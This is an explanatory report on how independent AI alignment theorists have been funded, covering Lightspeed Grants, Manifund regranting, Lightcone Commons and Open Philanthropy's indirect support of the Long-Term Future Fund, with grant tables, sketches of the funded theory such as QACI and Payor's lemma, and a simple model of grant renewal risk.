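A full SFF round takes months, and a theorist whose salary runs out in six weeks can't always wait for one. Two faster sources of funding opened in the summer of 2023. Lightspeed Grants used the SFF's method on a shorter timetable, with new evaluators. Manifund's regranting programme let a single person approve a grant without a panel.

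### The 2023 Lightspeed round

Oliver Habryka's team at Lightcone Infrastructure ran Lightspeed. Habryka had made grants for both the LTFF and the SFF, and thought applicants waited far too long for answers. He also wanted to stop what he called "donor chicken", in which each donor holds back to see whether someone else will pay first.

Applicants could ask for $5,000 to $5 million, using a form meant to take an hour or two. Applications closed on 6 July 2023. Lightspeed promised answers within 60 days, or within 14 days for people who explained why they needed a faster decision.

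The 14-day option worked less well than planned. More than 200 applicants had asked for a quick decision, with the full round as a fallback. In late July the organisers told them that there would be no more quick grants and that any money would now come from the full round. Those decisions were due in mid-August, which was still fast by charitable standards.

Lightcone chose about five people to evaluate the applications, based on their general reasoning and how many applicants and referees they knew. None of them evaluated for the previous or next SFF round, so a theorist rejected by one panel could apply to a completely different one.

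Lightspeed announced a budget of $5 million and ended up recommending $9.62 million, in two tranches, with Tallinn as the largest funder. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, its own evaluators recommended $9.16 million in the same half-year, so the newcomer was slightly the larger of the two. These are the Lightspeed awards that look like theory:

| Award | First tranche | Second tranche | Total |
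|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $438,000 | $55,000 | $493,000 |
| ALTER | $316,900 | $23,000 | $339,900 |
| Hebbar Cognition Theory | $203,200 | $66,000 | $269,200 |
| Payor Alignment Research | $210,000 | $56,000 | $266,000 |
| Jha Agent Foundations Research | $85,400 | $15,000 | $100,400 |
| Fox Agency Research | $31,500 | $1,000 | $32,500 |
| Agency Foundations Hackathon | $9,000 | $0 | $9,000 |
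| All seven | $1,294,000 | $216,000 | $1,510,000 |

The seven awards make up about 16% of the round, but this classification is based mostly on names. The SFF's table lists no purpose for 68 of Lightspeed's 95 awards, only a note that Lightspeed would announce one. "Cognition theory" could mean several things, and a hackathon on "agency foundations" might be about preserving human agency. Without the Hebbar, Fox and hackathon awards, the share falls to 12%. If six other awards with titles as vague as "Wang AI Safety Research" were all theory too, the share would be 22%. None of these figures includes groups such as ACS Research and Timaeus, which mix theory with other work.

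The seven theory awards took 23% of the $5.67 million in the first tranche and about 5% of the $3.95 million in the second. The first tranche was close to the budget Lightspeed had originally announced, so theory was among the first things the round funded. The extra money went mostly elsewhere, including to 27 projects that had received nothing in the first tranche. The reason may simply be that a theorist who already has a year's salary can't use much more.

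The SFF's own round recommended nothing for any of the seven, which does not necessarily mean the two panels disagreed. Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and the SFF took them into account to avoid funding anyone twice. Some of the seven may not have applied to the SFF.

### What Orthogonal was trying to do

Orthogonal received the largest award in the Lightspeed round, ahead of established organisations such as FAR AI. Tamsin Leake had founded it only that year, to work on "formal-goal alignment". The plan was to write down, in mathematics, a goal that would be safe for an AI to pursue as hard as it could. Building an AI able to pursue such a goal was a separate problem.

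Orthogonal's candidate was the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. A researcher opens a file containing a question, thinks for, say, a week, and saves a file containing an answer. The AI's goal then refers to that week:

1. Take the simple mathematical descriptions of the universe that contain the question file and, a week later, the answer file.
2. Swap in a different question, and work out which answer the researcher would have saved instead.
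3. Treat this as a function that turns questions into answers. The imagined researcher can pass notes to another run of the same week, so the thinking can continue for as long as it needs to.
4. Ask for a utility function, and have the AI maximise whatever comes back.

No computer could carry out this calculation, so the AI would have to estimate the result, as it might estimate a distant digit of pi. QACI therefore needs a good theory of logical uncertainty. Like Kosoy's superimitation, it also has to find a particular person inside a model of the entire universe. Kosoy would infer that person's goals from behaviour, while Leake would in effect ask the person. Asking avoids the problem that behaviour may not reveal goals precisely, but it requires enormous trust in one researcher's hypothetical weeks of thought. QACI is also useless without a system that reliably maximises a goal written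 in mathematics, and current training methods don't produce one.

The outside academics who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016 probably would not have chosen this as their top award. Whether that counts for or against Lightspeed depends on how much one trusts a few generalists to spot an unusual idea worth a year or two of work.

Orthogonal received more than the $493,000 in the table because an SFF speculator had advanced it $275,000. Under the round's rules, Lightspeed's second tranche of $55,000 and the SFF's recommendation of $0 counted toward the advance, but the first tranche of $438,000 did not. Orthogonal was therefore due $438,000 + $275,000 = $713,000, which is 45% more than the figure in the Lightspeed column. Adding the advance to the full $493,000 would give $768,000 and count the second tranche twice.

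With this correction, the seven projects were due about $1.73 million in total. Nearly a sixth of that came from a single speculator's decision.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found his best-known result, a short theorem in logic, before the Lightspeed round. It concerns programs that can read each other's source code and must decide whether to cooperate. A program that always cooperates is easy to exploit, and one that cooperates only with exact copies of itself misses most opportunities to cooperate.

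Write □x for "x is provable". Payor's lemma is that if a formal system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it also proves x. The proof takes six steps:

1. x → (□x → x), which is true in ordinary logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because if x is provable, then so is anything that step 1 derives from it.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because the system has just proved the statement inside the brackets.
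6. x, from steps 3 and 5.

Now let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Suppose each program follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that, if x is provable, then x is true". Together the rules give □(□x → x) → x, which is the lemma's assumption, so the system proves x and everyone cooperates. The programs only need to follow the same kind of rule, not be copies of each other, and a program that defects can't cause the others to prove falsely that everyone will cooperate.

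Researchers already knew how to get this kind of cooperation from Löb's theorem, which says that a system that proves □x → x also proves x. Payor's approach is simpler because it uses only two basic facts about provability, while the usual proof of Löb's theorem also needs a self-referential sentence. Unlike QACI, the result is small, complete and easy to check. It assumes that agents can read and reason about each other's code, which nobody can yet do with a large neural network.

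Payor's award is titled only "Alignment Research", so the $266,000 may have paid for something else. If the evaluators judged him on past work, as the LTFF had judged Wentworth and Kosoy, they at least had a finished theorem to assess.

Lightspeed's organisers had hoped to run more rounds with more money, but a prediction market at one point put the chance of another round before the end of 2024 at 30%. Lightspeed's money helped these theorists that summer, but they could not plan on it as a source of income.

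### How Manifund regrants work

Manifund (2025) says that a regrantor can get money into a researcher's bank account in less than a week. Regrantors publish their reasons, and they can approach people who haven't applied, whereas the LTFF and the SFF mostly wait for applications.

In October 2023, regrantor Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, a specialist in AI consciousness who was unsure whether to ask AI companies for help with his experiments. The grant paid for five weeks of Long's time, which he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Longview, another AI safety funder, rarely considers grants below $200,000.

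Manifund asks its regrantors to look for opportunities that larger funders haven't noticed, and says its donors don't want to pay for work Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway. That should favour agent foundations, which Open Philanthropy mostly didn't fund. Manifund also thinks that regrants suit early or urgent needs, and that the SFF or Open Philanthropy is a better source for an organisation's yearly budget. A theorist can therefore use a regrant to get started but will soon need another funder.

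Who the regrantors are also matters, because one of them has to find the researcher and believe in the work. None of the first ten in 2025 worked for an organisation devoted to alignment theory, although one of them, Richard Ngo, writes about theories of agency. Manifund's examples of subjects it wanted regrantors to cover were evaluations, interpretability, policy and fieldbuilding. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and CORAL's unfunded proposal suggests that none of them was looking for learning theory.

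In 2026 Manifund published six of its best results after asking an AI system to rank its past grants in hindsight. They are Long, Timaeus, a pair of interpretability projects, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the newsletter ChinaTalk and Apollo Research. Only Timaeus is close to alignment theory. The list suggests where the programme has been strongest, though a list of successes isn't representative of everything Manifund has funded.

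### Timaeus

Timaeus uses singular learning theory to study how neural networks develop during training. Sumio Watanabe created this mathematics for models in which many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour, as happens in neural networks. Its central formula gives each region of possible solutions a score, called the free energy, and a Bayesian learner prefers the region with the lowest score:

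F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the average error. The learning coefficient, λ, measures a solution's complexity and is smaller when many nearby parameter settings work equally well.

Suppose one solution has an average error 0.001 higher than another, but a learning coefficient 5 lower. With n examples, Bayesian learning favors the simpler, less accurate solution as long as 0.001n is less than 5 log n. It should switch to the more accurate one after about 54,500 examples. Timaeus looks for similar switches in real networks, which could show when a model acquires a new ability or internal structure. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, so only experiments can establish how well the formula applies to it.

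This work is theoretical but falls outside agent foundations. Singular learning theory is about neural networks specifically, and Timaeus can test its predictions on them, which probably made the work easier to fund than Kosoy's or Wentworth's.

Timaeus got its first money in August 2023, when Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch gave it a combined $143,000 through Manifund. Hubinger had also argued for Wentworth's 2021 grant as a guest manager at the LTFF, so he helped start theory projects through two funders. Later that year, Lightspeed recommended $29,400 for Timaeus and the SFF recommended $426,000. Manifund thinks public comments from Hubinger and Kidd probably helped Timaeus get the SFF's recommendation. Timaeus received more SFF money in 2024 and 2025, before its merger into Resolution and the $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

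### Did one grant pay for the whole programme?

Manifund argues that it did. It treats the $143,000 as an early stake in a start-up and calculates that the stake would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million the whole regranting programme had cost.

The comparison with a start-up is loose, because nobody gets any money back. Investors who pay more for a company's shares are betting on future profits, whereas the $160 million is a budget that Resolution still has to turn into useful research. At best, its size reflects how promising Coefficient Giving thinks Resolution is. If the research comes to nothing, the growth in Manifund's imaginary stake will reflect only how much funding Resolution received.

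Manifund claims only part of the credit for Resolution, since $7.6 million is less than 5% of the $160 million. But the stake has to grow about 36-fold to cover the programme's $5.2 million cost, and the margin is fairly thin. Taking away a third of the credit would leave $5.1 million. Lightspeed and the SFF recommended more than three times as much for Timaeus within months of the regrants, and Geoffrey Irving and others built the rest of Resolution. If the SFF would have funded Timaeus anyway, Manifund's contribution was to let it start a few months earlier. If the founders would otherwise have given up and taken other jobs, Manifund deserves far more credit. The second possibility is plausible for a new group with no other funding, but very hard to check.

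Choosing the best grant in hindsight is less of a problem for Manifund, which wants to show that the programme as a whole was worth its cost, than for anyone deciding whether to fund the next round of regrants. One big enough success can justify the programme's cost even if every other grant achieved nothing, provided none did serious harm, but a programme that depends on one enormous success might easily not have another. The second-best grant by this measure may be the one to Apollo Research, where Manifund estimates a tenfold return on $335,000. That comes to $3.35 million, about two thirds of the programme's cost, and by then Apollo had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the SFF.

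This measure is flawed for theory because it rewards regrantors for funding a project before the large funders do. A regrantor who backed a brilliant mathematician whom Coefficient Giving never funded would score close to zero. Timaeus is therefore good evidence that regrantors can find promising theory before a large funder supports it, but it doesn't show whether they are right about the kinds of theory that large funders don't fund.

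### Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Habryka's team launched Lightcone Commons, a platform that lets many donors use a version of the S-process together. It runs a funding round every three months. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, and Lightcone Commons estimated about $20 million. The expected funders included Tallinn and Moskovitz, with about $2 million each from the LTFF and the ARM Fund, another AI safety fund.

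Donors can rank projects themselves, or rank evaluators and follow their choices. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, donors with $10 million and $1 million would pay $100,000 and $10,000 towards a $110,000 grant. Nobody can veto a grant that someone else wants to make, so a project can still be funded with only one determined supporter.

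Several of the rules should suit independent theorists:

- Individuals can apply, and Lightcone will provide fiscal sponsorship if their work counts as charitable.
- The form described in Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* has only four required sections, and applicants can keep editing their answers after they submit them.
- Lightcone imports recent applications from Manifund and the LTFF, so a proposal that attracts no interest on Manifund can still reach larger donors.
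- No one needs a speculation grant to get a full hearing.
- Evaluators don't have to read every application, and Lightcone encourages them to stick to what they know.

The last of these may matter most, because it would let a mathematician evaluate only theory. That would have been awkward in an SFF round, where every evaluator has to skim every application. A donor would still have to trust that mathematician with some money. The pay also favors large grants, because evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct. An evaluator would earn $1,600 for funding a theorist's $80,000 salary and $40,000 for a $2 million grant to a laboratory, though the theorist's work might take longer to understand. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he is one of the first-round evaluators, so agent foundations had at least one sympathetic reader.

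Donors can leave at any point before they lock in their grants. After that they have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars anyone who doesn't from future rounds. This gives some protection against a repeat of the FTX collapse, but grantees could still go unpaid if a donor defaults, because Lightcone promises only to try to find a replacement.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the wealth of the two best-known donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, depends heavily on AI companies. A crash in AI shares could therefore shrink the SFF, Coefficient Giving and Lightcone Commons together. Others worry about too much money moving too freely. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, sees signs of a return to the freewheeling regranting of 2022 and asks what Lightcone Commons could do to make it go better this time.

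By mid-November 2026, the first round's funders had finalized their grants and Lightcone Commons had published a report on the results. The share of money going to theory may be harder to track than at Manifund, because Lightcone Commons lets donors decide whether to make their grants public.

At least one donor planned to use Lightcone Commons to fund work close to alignment theory. Max Harms runs a small fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, announced $48,000 in prizes on top of $27,000 awarded in July, shared among about two dozen researchers. The prizes reward finished work, so Harms can read the results before paying for them. He left out Wentworth and several other leading figures because he wanted the money to go to people who hadn't already "made it". He planned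 to make further small grants to corrigibility projects through Lightcone Commons.

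## Open Philanthropy's money inside the Long-Term Future Fund

When several donors pay into one pool, it is hard to say who funded a particular researcher. Open Philanthropy made no known direct grant to Wentworth or Kosoy, but it supplied a large part of the LTFF's budget while the LTFF paid them both.

This is indirect funding, in which one donor's money reaches a researcher through another fund that chooses the recipient. Asking whether Open Philanthropy "funded" Wentworth mixes up three questions: whose dollars the LTFF spent, who decided that he should get them, and what would have happened if Open Philanthropy had given the LTFF nothing. A donor can supply half of a stipend that the researcher would have received even without that donor.

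### How close the two organisations were

The Long-Term Future Fund told its donors in spring 2021 that it had spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend $3–8 million in 2021. It applied to larger funders for the difference. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, their report on the grants of late 2021, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues guessed that small donors would no longer give enough and that the fund would rely mainly on large ones.

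By then the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, already worked for Open Philanthropy, one of those large funders. Bergal joined the LTFF in June 2020, became chair in February 2021 and took the Open Philanthropy job that April, according to EA Funds. Bergal reported to Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking to build up the community of people working on the long-run future. Zabel also sat on the board of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), the charity that housed EA Funds, and regularly advised the head of EA Funds on strategy and daily business.

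Open Philanthropy also paid the entire operations budget of EA Funds, about $700,000 a year, in the year before August 2023. It made one grant of $573,000, mostly for staff who handled technology and grant logistics, and gave another $150,000 with a regranting award in 2023. These two sums total $723,000 and probably covered most or all of that year's costs.

Because of this arrangement, everything the public donated went to grantees, and Open Philanthropy helped pay to process every LTFF grant, including those funded by other donors. Fund manager Linchuan Zhang (Linch 2023) put the LTFF's fair share of operating costs at $400,000 a year, about 4% of the roughly $10 million it gave away in 2022. The sums per researcher were therefore small, at about $8,000 on a $200,000 stipend.

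None of this shows that Open Philanthropy picked the theorists. Hubinger wrote the case for Wentworth's 2021 grant, and Habryka wrote the one for Kosoy's. Bergal evaluated other applications and added a disclaimer to those write-ups that the views were personal and that readers shouldn't treat the LTFF's decisions as a sign of what Open Philanthropy would do. Still, a chair can influence a fund without evaluating every grant. EA Funds later hoped that a separation would make it feel less "beholden" to Open Philanthropy, which implies that it had felt somewhat beholden before.

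### Where the LTFF's money came from

Published records give only a partial picture of the LTFF's income:

| Year | Open Philanthropy | Jaan Tallinn, through the SFF | Other donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2,583,000 | $2,092,000 | Unclear |
| 2022 | 40–45% of funding, perhaps $4–4.5 million | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2023 | $3.5 million in matching money, plus part of a $3 million award shared with another fund | Unclear | At least $1.75 million |

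Tallinn's 2021 total combines the $675,000 listed as received in Bergal, Habryka and colleagues' report *July 2021* with the $1,417,000 listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The $1,417,000 and Open Philanthropy's grant both arrived at the end of the year, and together they add up to exactly $4 million. The most likely explanation is that the LTFF wanted $4 million and Open Philanthropy paid whatever the SFF didn't.

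If so, an extra $100,000 from Tallinn would have reduced Open Philanthropy's grant by $100,000 and left the LTFF with no more to spend. Linch later warned donors about this problem with Open Philanthropy's fixed grants, saying that a dollar raised from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give the LTFF a dollar less and spend that dollar on its other projects.

Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF are easy to count twice. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* lists $7,783,000 in February 2022, covering two grants over two years for the LTFF and its sister, the EA Infrastructure Fund. Subtracting $2,583,000 leaves exactly $5.2 million, so this entry probably includes the LTFF's 2021 grant under a later date. Open Philanthropy gave a further $4,929,000 to the EA Infrastructure Fund alone, and that money isn't part of the LTFF's income.

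Bergal and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's 2022 funding at about 45%, while Linch put it at 40%. Linch also wrote that the fund paid out $12 million that year, which is probably too high, because Bergal and colleagues reported $12.16 million for the sixteen months from January 2022 to April 2023, and the fund was spending about $1 million a month by spring 2023. Around $10 million fits better, and EA Funds gave the same estimate when a reader asked.

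On that basis, Open Philanthropy supplied $4–4.5 million in 2022, but only the $2,583,000 can be traced to the LTFF. Either the published entries are incomplete, or the percentages refer to a smaller total than the year's grants.

The first 2023 award was $3,150,000. Good Ventures set aside $150,000 of it for operations and left the rest for the two funds to regrant, but the split between them isn't public. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)* records another $5,026,513, which is probably the payment of matching money rather than a new grant. Subtracting the LTFF's $3.5 million leaves about $1.53 million. The EA Infrastructure Fund had earned about $1.3 million in matching money by late December, and the award also covered some operating costs.

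### The 2023 separation and the match

EA Funds and Open Philanthropy announced in August 2023 that they would become more independent of each other. Both had become more interested in having a visibly independent grantmaker since the FTX Future Fund collapsed. EA Funds thought that small projects relied too heavily on one funder and that people might disagree with Open Philanthropy more freely if it had less control over their income. It also wanted to be able to fund work that Open Philanthropy considered less promising.

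Bergal was to step down as chair in October, and the head of EA Funds would stop meeting regularly with Zabel. However, EA Funds did not rule out having Open Philanthropy employees as ordinary fund managers, and Zabel stayed on the parent charity's board until 28 March 2024, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024).

Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match. For six months, it would give $2 for every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million for each of the two funds. The LTFF needed $1.75 million in eligible donations to claim the full amount. It had raised about $1.1 million by mid-September, and it announced on 21 December that donors had given enough to claim the full match.

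The change came when the LTFF was short of money. In early July it had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and its managers put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants they wanted to make on hold until they knew how much money they would have. So applicants could lose funding or wait longer for it because of a change in Open Philanthropy's relationship with the LTFF, even if nobody at Open Philanthropy had read their proposals.

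Open Philanthropy did not match gifts from anyone who gave more than $5 million a year to the two funds combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. The second rule would probably have excluded Tallinn, given the size of the SFF's awards that year. Zabel's reason was that matching such gifts might make the funds more dependent on the existing major donors. The funds also had to keep operating in broadly the same way as before, so Open Philanthropy kept some control over the kind of fund it was paying for.

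Some of the matched donations had already passed through another grantmaker. Hubinger committed most of his remaining Manifund regranting budget to the LTFF. He admitted that this "sort of defeats the purpose of regranting", but thought the LTFF's shortage of money justified it. A dollar from a Manifund donor could thus go through Hubinger to the LTFF, be matched with two dollars from Open Philanthropy, and then go to a researcher chosen only by the LTFF's managers.

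Zhang told donors on Manifund that saying Open Philanthropy's 2:1 match tripled the good their donations did overstated its effect. He was reasonably confident that Open Philanthropy wouldn't give the LTFF the money without their donations, but the money came out of Open Philanthropy's budget for the long-run future, and Zabel confirmed that it would probably have gone to other grants from the same budget. Each dollar donated therefore moved two dollars from projects that Open Philanthropy's staff would have picked to projects that the LTFF picked. This was a very good deal for donors who thought the LTFF had much better taste in research than Open Philanthropy, but the match added little for those who trusted both about equally.

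### Dividing up a $200,000 stipend

The simplest way to attribute a grant is to split it among donors in proportion to their shares of the pool. If the pool contained only matched donations, two thirds of it would come from Open Philanthropy, and so would about $133,000 of a $200,000 stipend.

The LTFF aimed to raise $6.2 million over the six months, with $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $2.7 million from other donors, including about $1 million that Open Philanthropy would not match. Open Philanthropy's share would be 56%, or about $113,000 of the stipend.

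Wentworth's 2023 award of about $200,000 came before the match, so the share from 2022 is a better guide. The same goes for his 2022 grant and for Kosoy's grant of April 2023:

| Grant | Amount | Open Philanthropy's share at 40–45% |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth, September 2022 | $180,000 | $72,000–$81,000 |
| Kosoy, April 2023 | $100,000 | $40,000–$45,000 |
| Wentworth, 2023 | About $200,000 | $80,000–$90,000 |

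This method puts Open Philanthropy's contribution to the two researchers' funding at roughly $200,000. The estimate assumes that its share was about the same in early 2023 as in 2022. It excludes Wentworth's $50,000 award from late 2021, which a private donor funded.

Open Philanthropy's share of the pool does not show which grants the LTFF would have dropped without its money. The fund's managers had sorted possible grants into tiers by how large the fund's budget would have to be before they made them. By September 2023 the LTFF had raised $1.1 million from donors, which the match turned into $3.3 million. Linch said this was enough for every project in the $1 million tier and about half of those in the $5 million tier.

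If the donors had given the same $1.1 million without a match, the LTFF could still have paid for the $1 million tier, but very little beyond it.

- A theorist in the $1 million tier would have received the $200,000 anyway. Open Philanthropy's counterfactual contribution is zero, although about $133,000 of the money was its own.
- A theorist in the part of the $5 million tier that the match made affordable would have received nothing. Open Philanthropy's counterfactual contribution is the full $200,000, although a third of the money came from other people.

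Wentworth was probably among the fund's highest-ranked applicants, because most of the managers had scored his 2021 application highly, though they might have offered him less money. Kosoy's rank is harder to guess because the managers' support for her rested mainly on references.

The LTFF's managers raised their standards at the end of 2022, after funding for the whole field had fallen. They estimated that 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would not have met the new standard. Losing 40–45% of the budget would have been a bigger shock, but a grant that several managers strongly supported could well have been funded anyway.

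These estimates unrealistically assume that other donors would have behaved the same way. One donor on Manifund would have liked the LTFF to work differently but kept giving while the match lasted because it was "too good of a deal". Without the match, the LTFF might therefore have raised less than $1.1 million. But Tallinn or someone else might have filled a visible gap. Linch thought there was a fairly high probability that other funders would have supported any given highlighted LTFF grant in some form.

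Counterfactual contributions also can't be added together. For example, a donor might give $66,667, Open Philanthropy might add $133,333, and the LTFF might fund a $200,000 stipend that would otherwise not exist. The donor can take credit for all $200,000, because Open Philanthropy would not have given its part alone. If nobody could do the research for a third of the money, Open Philanthropy can also take credit for all $200,000. The two claims add up to $400,000, twice the actual stipend. Shares of the pool are therefore the right basis for totaling spending on theory, while counterfactual estimates are useful for judging whether a particular donor's decision mattered.

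### Delegation or general support

Open Philanthropy may have deliberately used the LTFF to make speculative bets that its own staff weren't placed to make. Zabel's explanation of the match gives this some support. She wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to encourage other grantmakers in order "to guard against our own potential blindspots", while saving money for the projects that seemed best to it. She also said the LTFF and its sister fund had often supported projects that Open Philanthropy hadn't come across but that seemed valuable to it.

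Open Philanthropy could easily have known that some of these projects were theoretical. The LTFF had published its reasons for funding Wentworth months before Open Philanthropy's grant at the end of 2021, and the fund's chair was by then an Open Philanthropy employee. Open Philanthropy could have asked the LTFF to exclude theory, much as it later limited its grant to ALTER to policy work, but the published purposes of its LTFF grants include no such restriction.

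But those purposes don't mention theory either, or any other kind of alignment research. Good Ventures said the February 2022 money would help effective altruist projects get talent, capital and knowledge, and classified it as building the community of people who work on the long-run future. Zabel's team made community-building grants, which differs from judging mathematics. She cautioned that the match was not necessarily a strong endorsement of the funds, let alone of any particular grantee.

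Theory was also a small part of what the LTFF funded. Its grants to Wentworth, Kosoy and the two researchers studying modularity came to 2.5% of what it paid out between January 2022 and April 2023. The fund made other theoretical grants in that period, but even if the true share were several times higher, theory would be an unlikely reason for Open Philanthropy's support.

Zabel made her comment about blind spots in August 2023, while explaining a new arrangement. By then the LTFF had already made its 2022 grant to Wentworth and its 2023 grant to Kosoy using money from the older, fixed grants, so her comment is weaker evidence about why Open Philanthropy gave that earlier money.

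The best-supported account combines parts of both readings. Open Philanthropy delegated the work of finding and judging small projects in general, and theory received some of the money because the LTFF's managers liked it. If they had preferred interpretability, the same grants would have paid for more interpretability work.

### From the match to the fund's closure

Open Philanthropy kept funding operating expenses after the separation. In January 2025 it recommended another $602,000 for these expenses across all of EA Funds, mostly for salaries in operations and grant logistics, according to Good Ventures' *EA Funds — Operating Expenses (2025)*. That July, EA Funds left Effective Ventures and merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism, as planned and described in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*.

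In late 2024 Zhang was still telling donors that the LTFF had to turn down many applications it expected to be very valuable. By the time the fund closed in August 2026, lack of money was no longer the obvious problem. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives the remaining balance as about $3.7 million, enough for three years at the LTFF's 2025 rate of grantmaking. The managers thought their other work mattered more, and many other funders had started making small grants in AI safety.

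EA Funds planned to use about $900,000 of the balance to start the Transformative AI Fund. The LTFF's managers kept control of the other $2.8 million and intended it for existing applicants and the first round of Lightcone Commons, which Moskovitz also funds. It isn't clear how much of this balance originally came from Open Philanthropy.

Habryka was on both sides of that transfer, as an LTFF manager and the founder of Lightcone Commons, so Lightcone waived its 5% in fees. A reader replied that the fees were less of a problem than the size of the field, because the people choosing the grants will often be friends or former colleagues of the people receiving them. The criticism is fair, and it applies to theory more than to most subjects because so few people can evaluate theoretical work.

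EA Funds retired the LTFF's name because it thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. That was certainly true of its grants to theorists. Habryka, who argued for Wentworth's first grant and for Kosoy's, now makes grants through Lightcone Commons. The Transformative AI Fund has a new team, with the LTFF's former head as an adviser. EA Funds says it will focus mainly on technical AI safety and governance, which could include theoretical work but doesn't guarantee funding for it.

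Small donors have also lost a familiar recommendation. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and relied on that evaluation when recommending where to donate. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the evaluation can't carry over to a fund with a new team and a different scope. The organization lists the Transformative AI Fund on its platform but doesn't yet recommend it.

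## What short grants do to independent theorists

When a fund like the LTFF closes, the theorists it supported need another source of income before their current grants run out. Their financial security depends on four measurable factors: how long each grant lasts, how often funders renew it, how long applicants wait for the money, and how many independent donors might fund them.

### Length and renewal

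Small funders mostly pay theorists for a year or less at a time. One of Wentworth's successive LTFF grants was for a year, and his apprentice got nine months of funding. Kosoy's 2023 grant ran for two years but covered only half her stipend.

Bergal and colleagues report that the LTFF paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000 each. Kosoy's full stipend was $100,000 a year, so an average grant would have covered four and a half months of it. This is only a rough guide, because many of the grants weren't salaries. SFF awards are larger and usually go to "general support" with no stated length, so how long they last depends on how quickly the recipient spends them.

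Renewal rates are harder to find. The LTFF reported that it accepted 50% of applications, or 37.4% including those it rejected at first glance, but these figures don't separate first-time applicants from earlier grantees applying again. Asya Bergal, stepping down as the fund's chair, admitted in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that the broader community had "fairly little insight" into how the fund operated.

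The SFF's public lists are a crude substitute. At least 34 of the 80 projects in the 2024 round (43%) appear again in 2025. At least 45 of the 88 projects in the 2025 round (51%) appear in the list for the 2026 main round, and up to five others may have returned under new names. Seven of the 2025 projects were in agent foundations, counting James Payor's. Three of them returned (Payor, Eisenstat and the Agent Foundations Field Network's technical research) and four did not (CORAL, Wentworth, Lorell and the network's algorithm design project). One more return would have put theory's rate above the average, so there is no real sign that theory fares worse than other work.

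These percentages probably understate the chance of renewal. Some projects still had money and didn't apply. Others may have applied to the three themed rounds that the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran alongside the main one in 2026. Some come back after a gap. The research group Simplex, for example, received $74,000 in 2024, nothing in 2025 and $647,000 in 2026.

Renewal can also mean a much smaller grant. The S-process recommended $1.05 million for the Topos Institute across two rounds in 2022, but only $73,000 across two rounds in 2023. A $70,000 advance helped, and Tallinn gave Topos another $400,000 outside the main round in 2024, but the funding was too unpredictable for Topos to plan its payroll around it.

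### A simple model of renewal

Suppose a researcher has a 75% chance of renewal every year. The chance of getting through three renewals is 0.75³, or about 42%. Shorter grants make this worse, because the researcher faces more decisions in the same period:

| Length of each grant | Renewal decisions in three years | Chance of passing all, at 75% each | Chance of passing all, at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|
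| Six months | 6 | 18% | 2% |
| One year | 3 | 42% | 13% |
| Two years | 1 | 75% | 50% |

The 75% is an assumption, and a fairly generous one next to the SFF's lists.

A second funder should help a lot. If either funder could support the researcher alone, and each independently has a 75% chance of renewing each year, both would refuse in only one year out of sixteen on average, and the researcher's chance of lasting three years would rise to 82%.

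If both funders get their money from one donor, who has a 20% chance each year of ending support for theory, and each funder still renews 75% of the time overall, the researcher's chance of lasting three years is only 51%, not much better than with one funder. If the donor's chance of leaving is 5%, the researcher's chance of lasting three years rises to 75%. A second funder therefore adds much more safety when the main danger is an unsympathetic evaluator than when it is the donor leaving.

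Tallinn's money has supported several of the funders theorists use. By the SFF's figures, it and Lightspeed together recommended about $762,000 for the LTFF in late 2023. The SFF recommended $90,000 for Manifund the following year. Tallinn has paid for SFF rounds every year since 2021, and the totals have been rising. So far, theorists have been at greater risk of rejection by evaluators than of Tallinn withdrawing his money, so separate panels have been worth having even when he funds them.

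Moskovitz joined as a donor in the 2026 round and gave most of the money that went to theorists, including $198,000 of Payor's $207,000, $435,000 of Eisenstat's $500,000, and $1 million of the $1,019,000 for Dovetail, another agent foundations group. If Moskovitz left and Tallinn didn't make up the difference, Payor's funding would fall to $9,000.

More donors may emerge. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead wrote in August 2026 that there was significant interest in how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. These employees would probably see their fortunes rise and fall together, so they would diversify funding less than the same number of unrelated donors.

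### Waiting for the money

In 2023 Linch said the LTFF's median response time over the previous year was about four weeks, "with high variance". The fund wanted to halve the median and answer 95% of applicants within four weeks. Legal complications and a bug in the application tracking system caused some of the longest delays.

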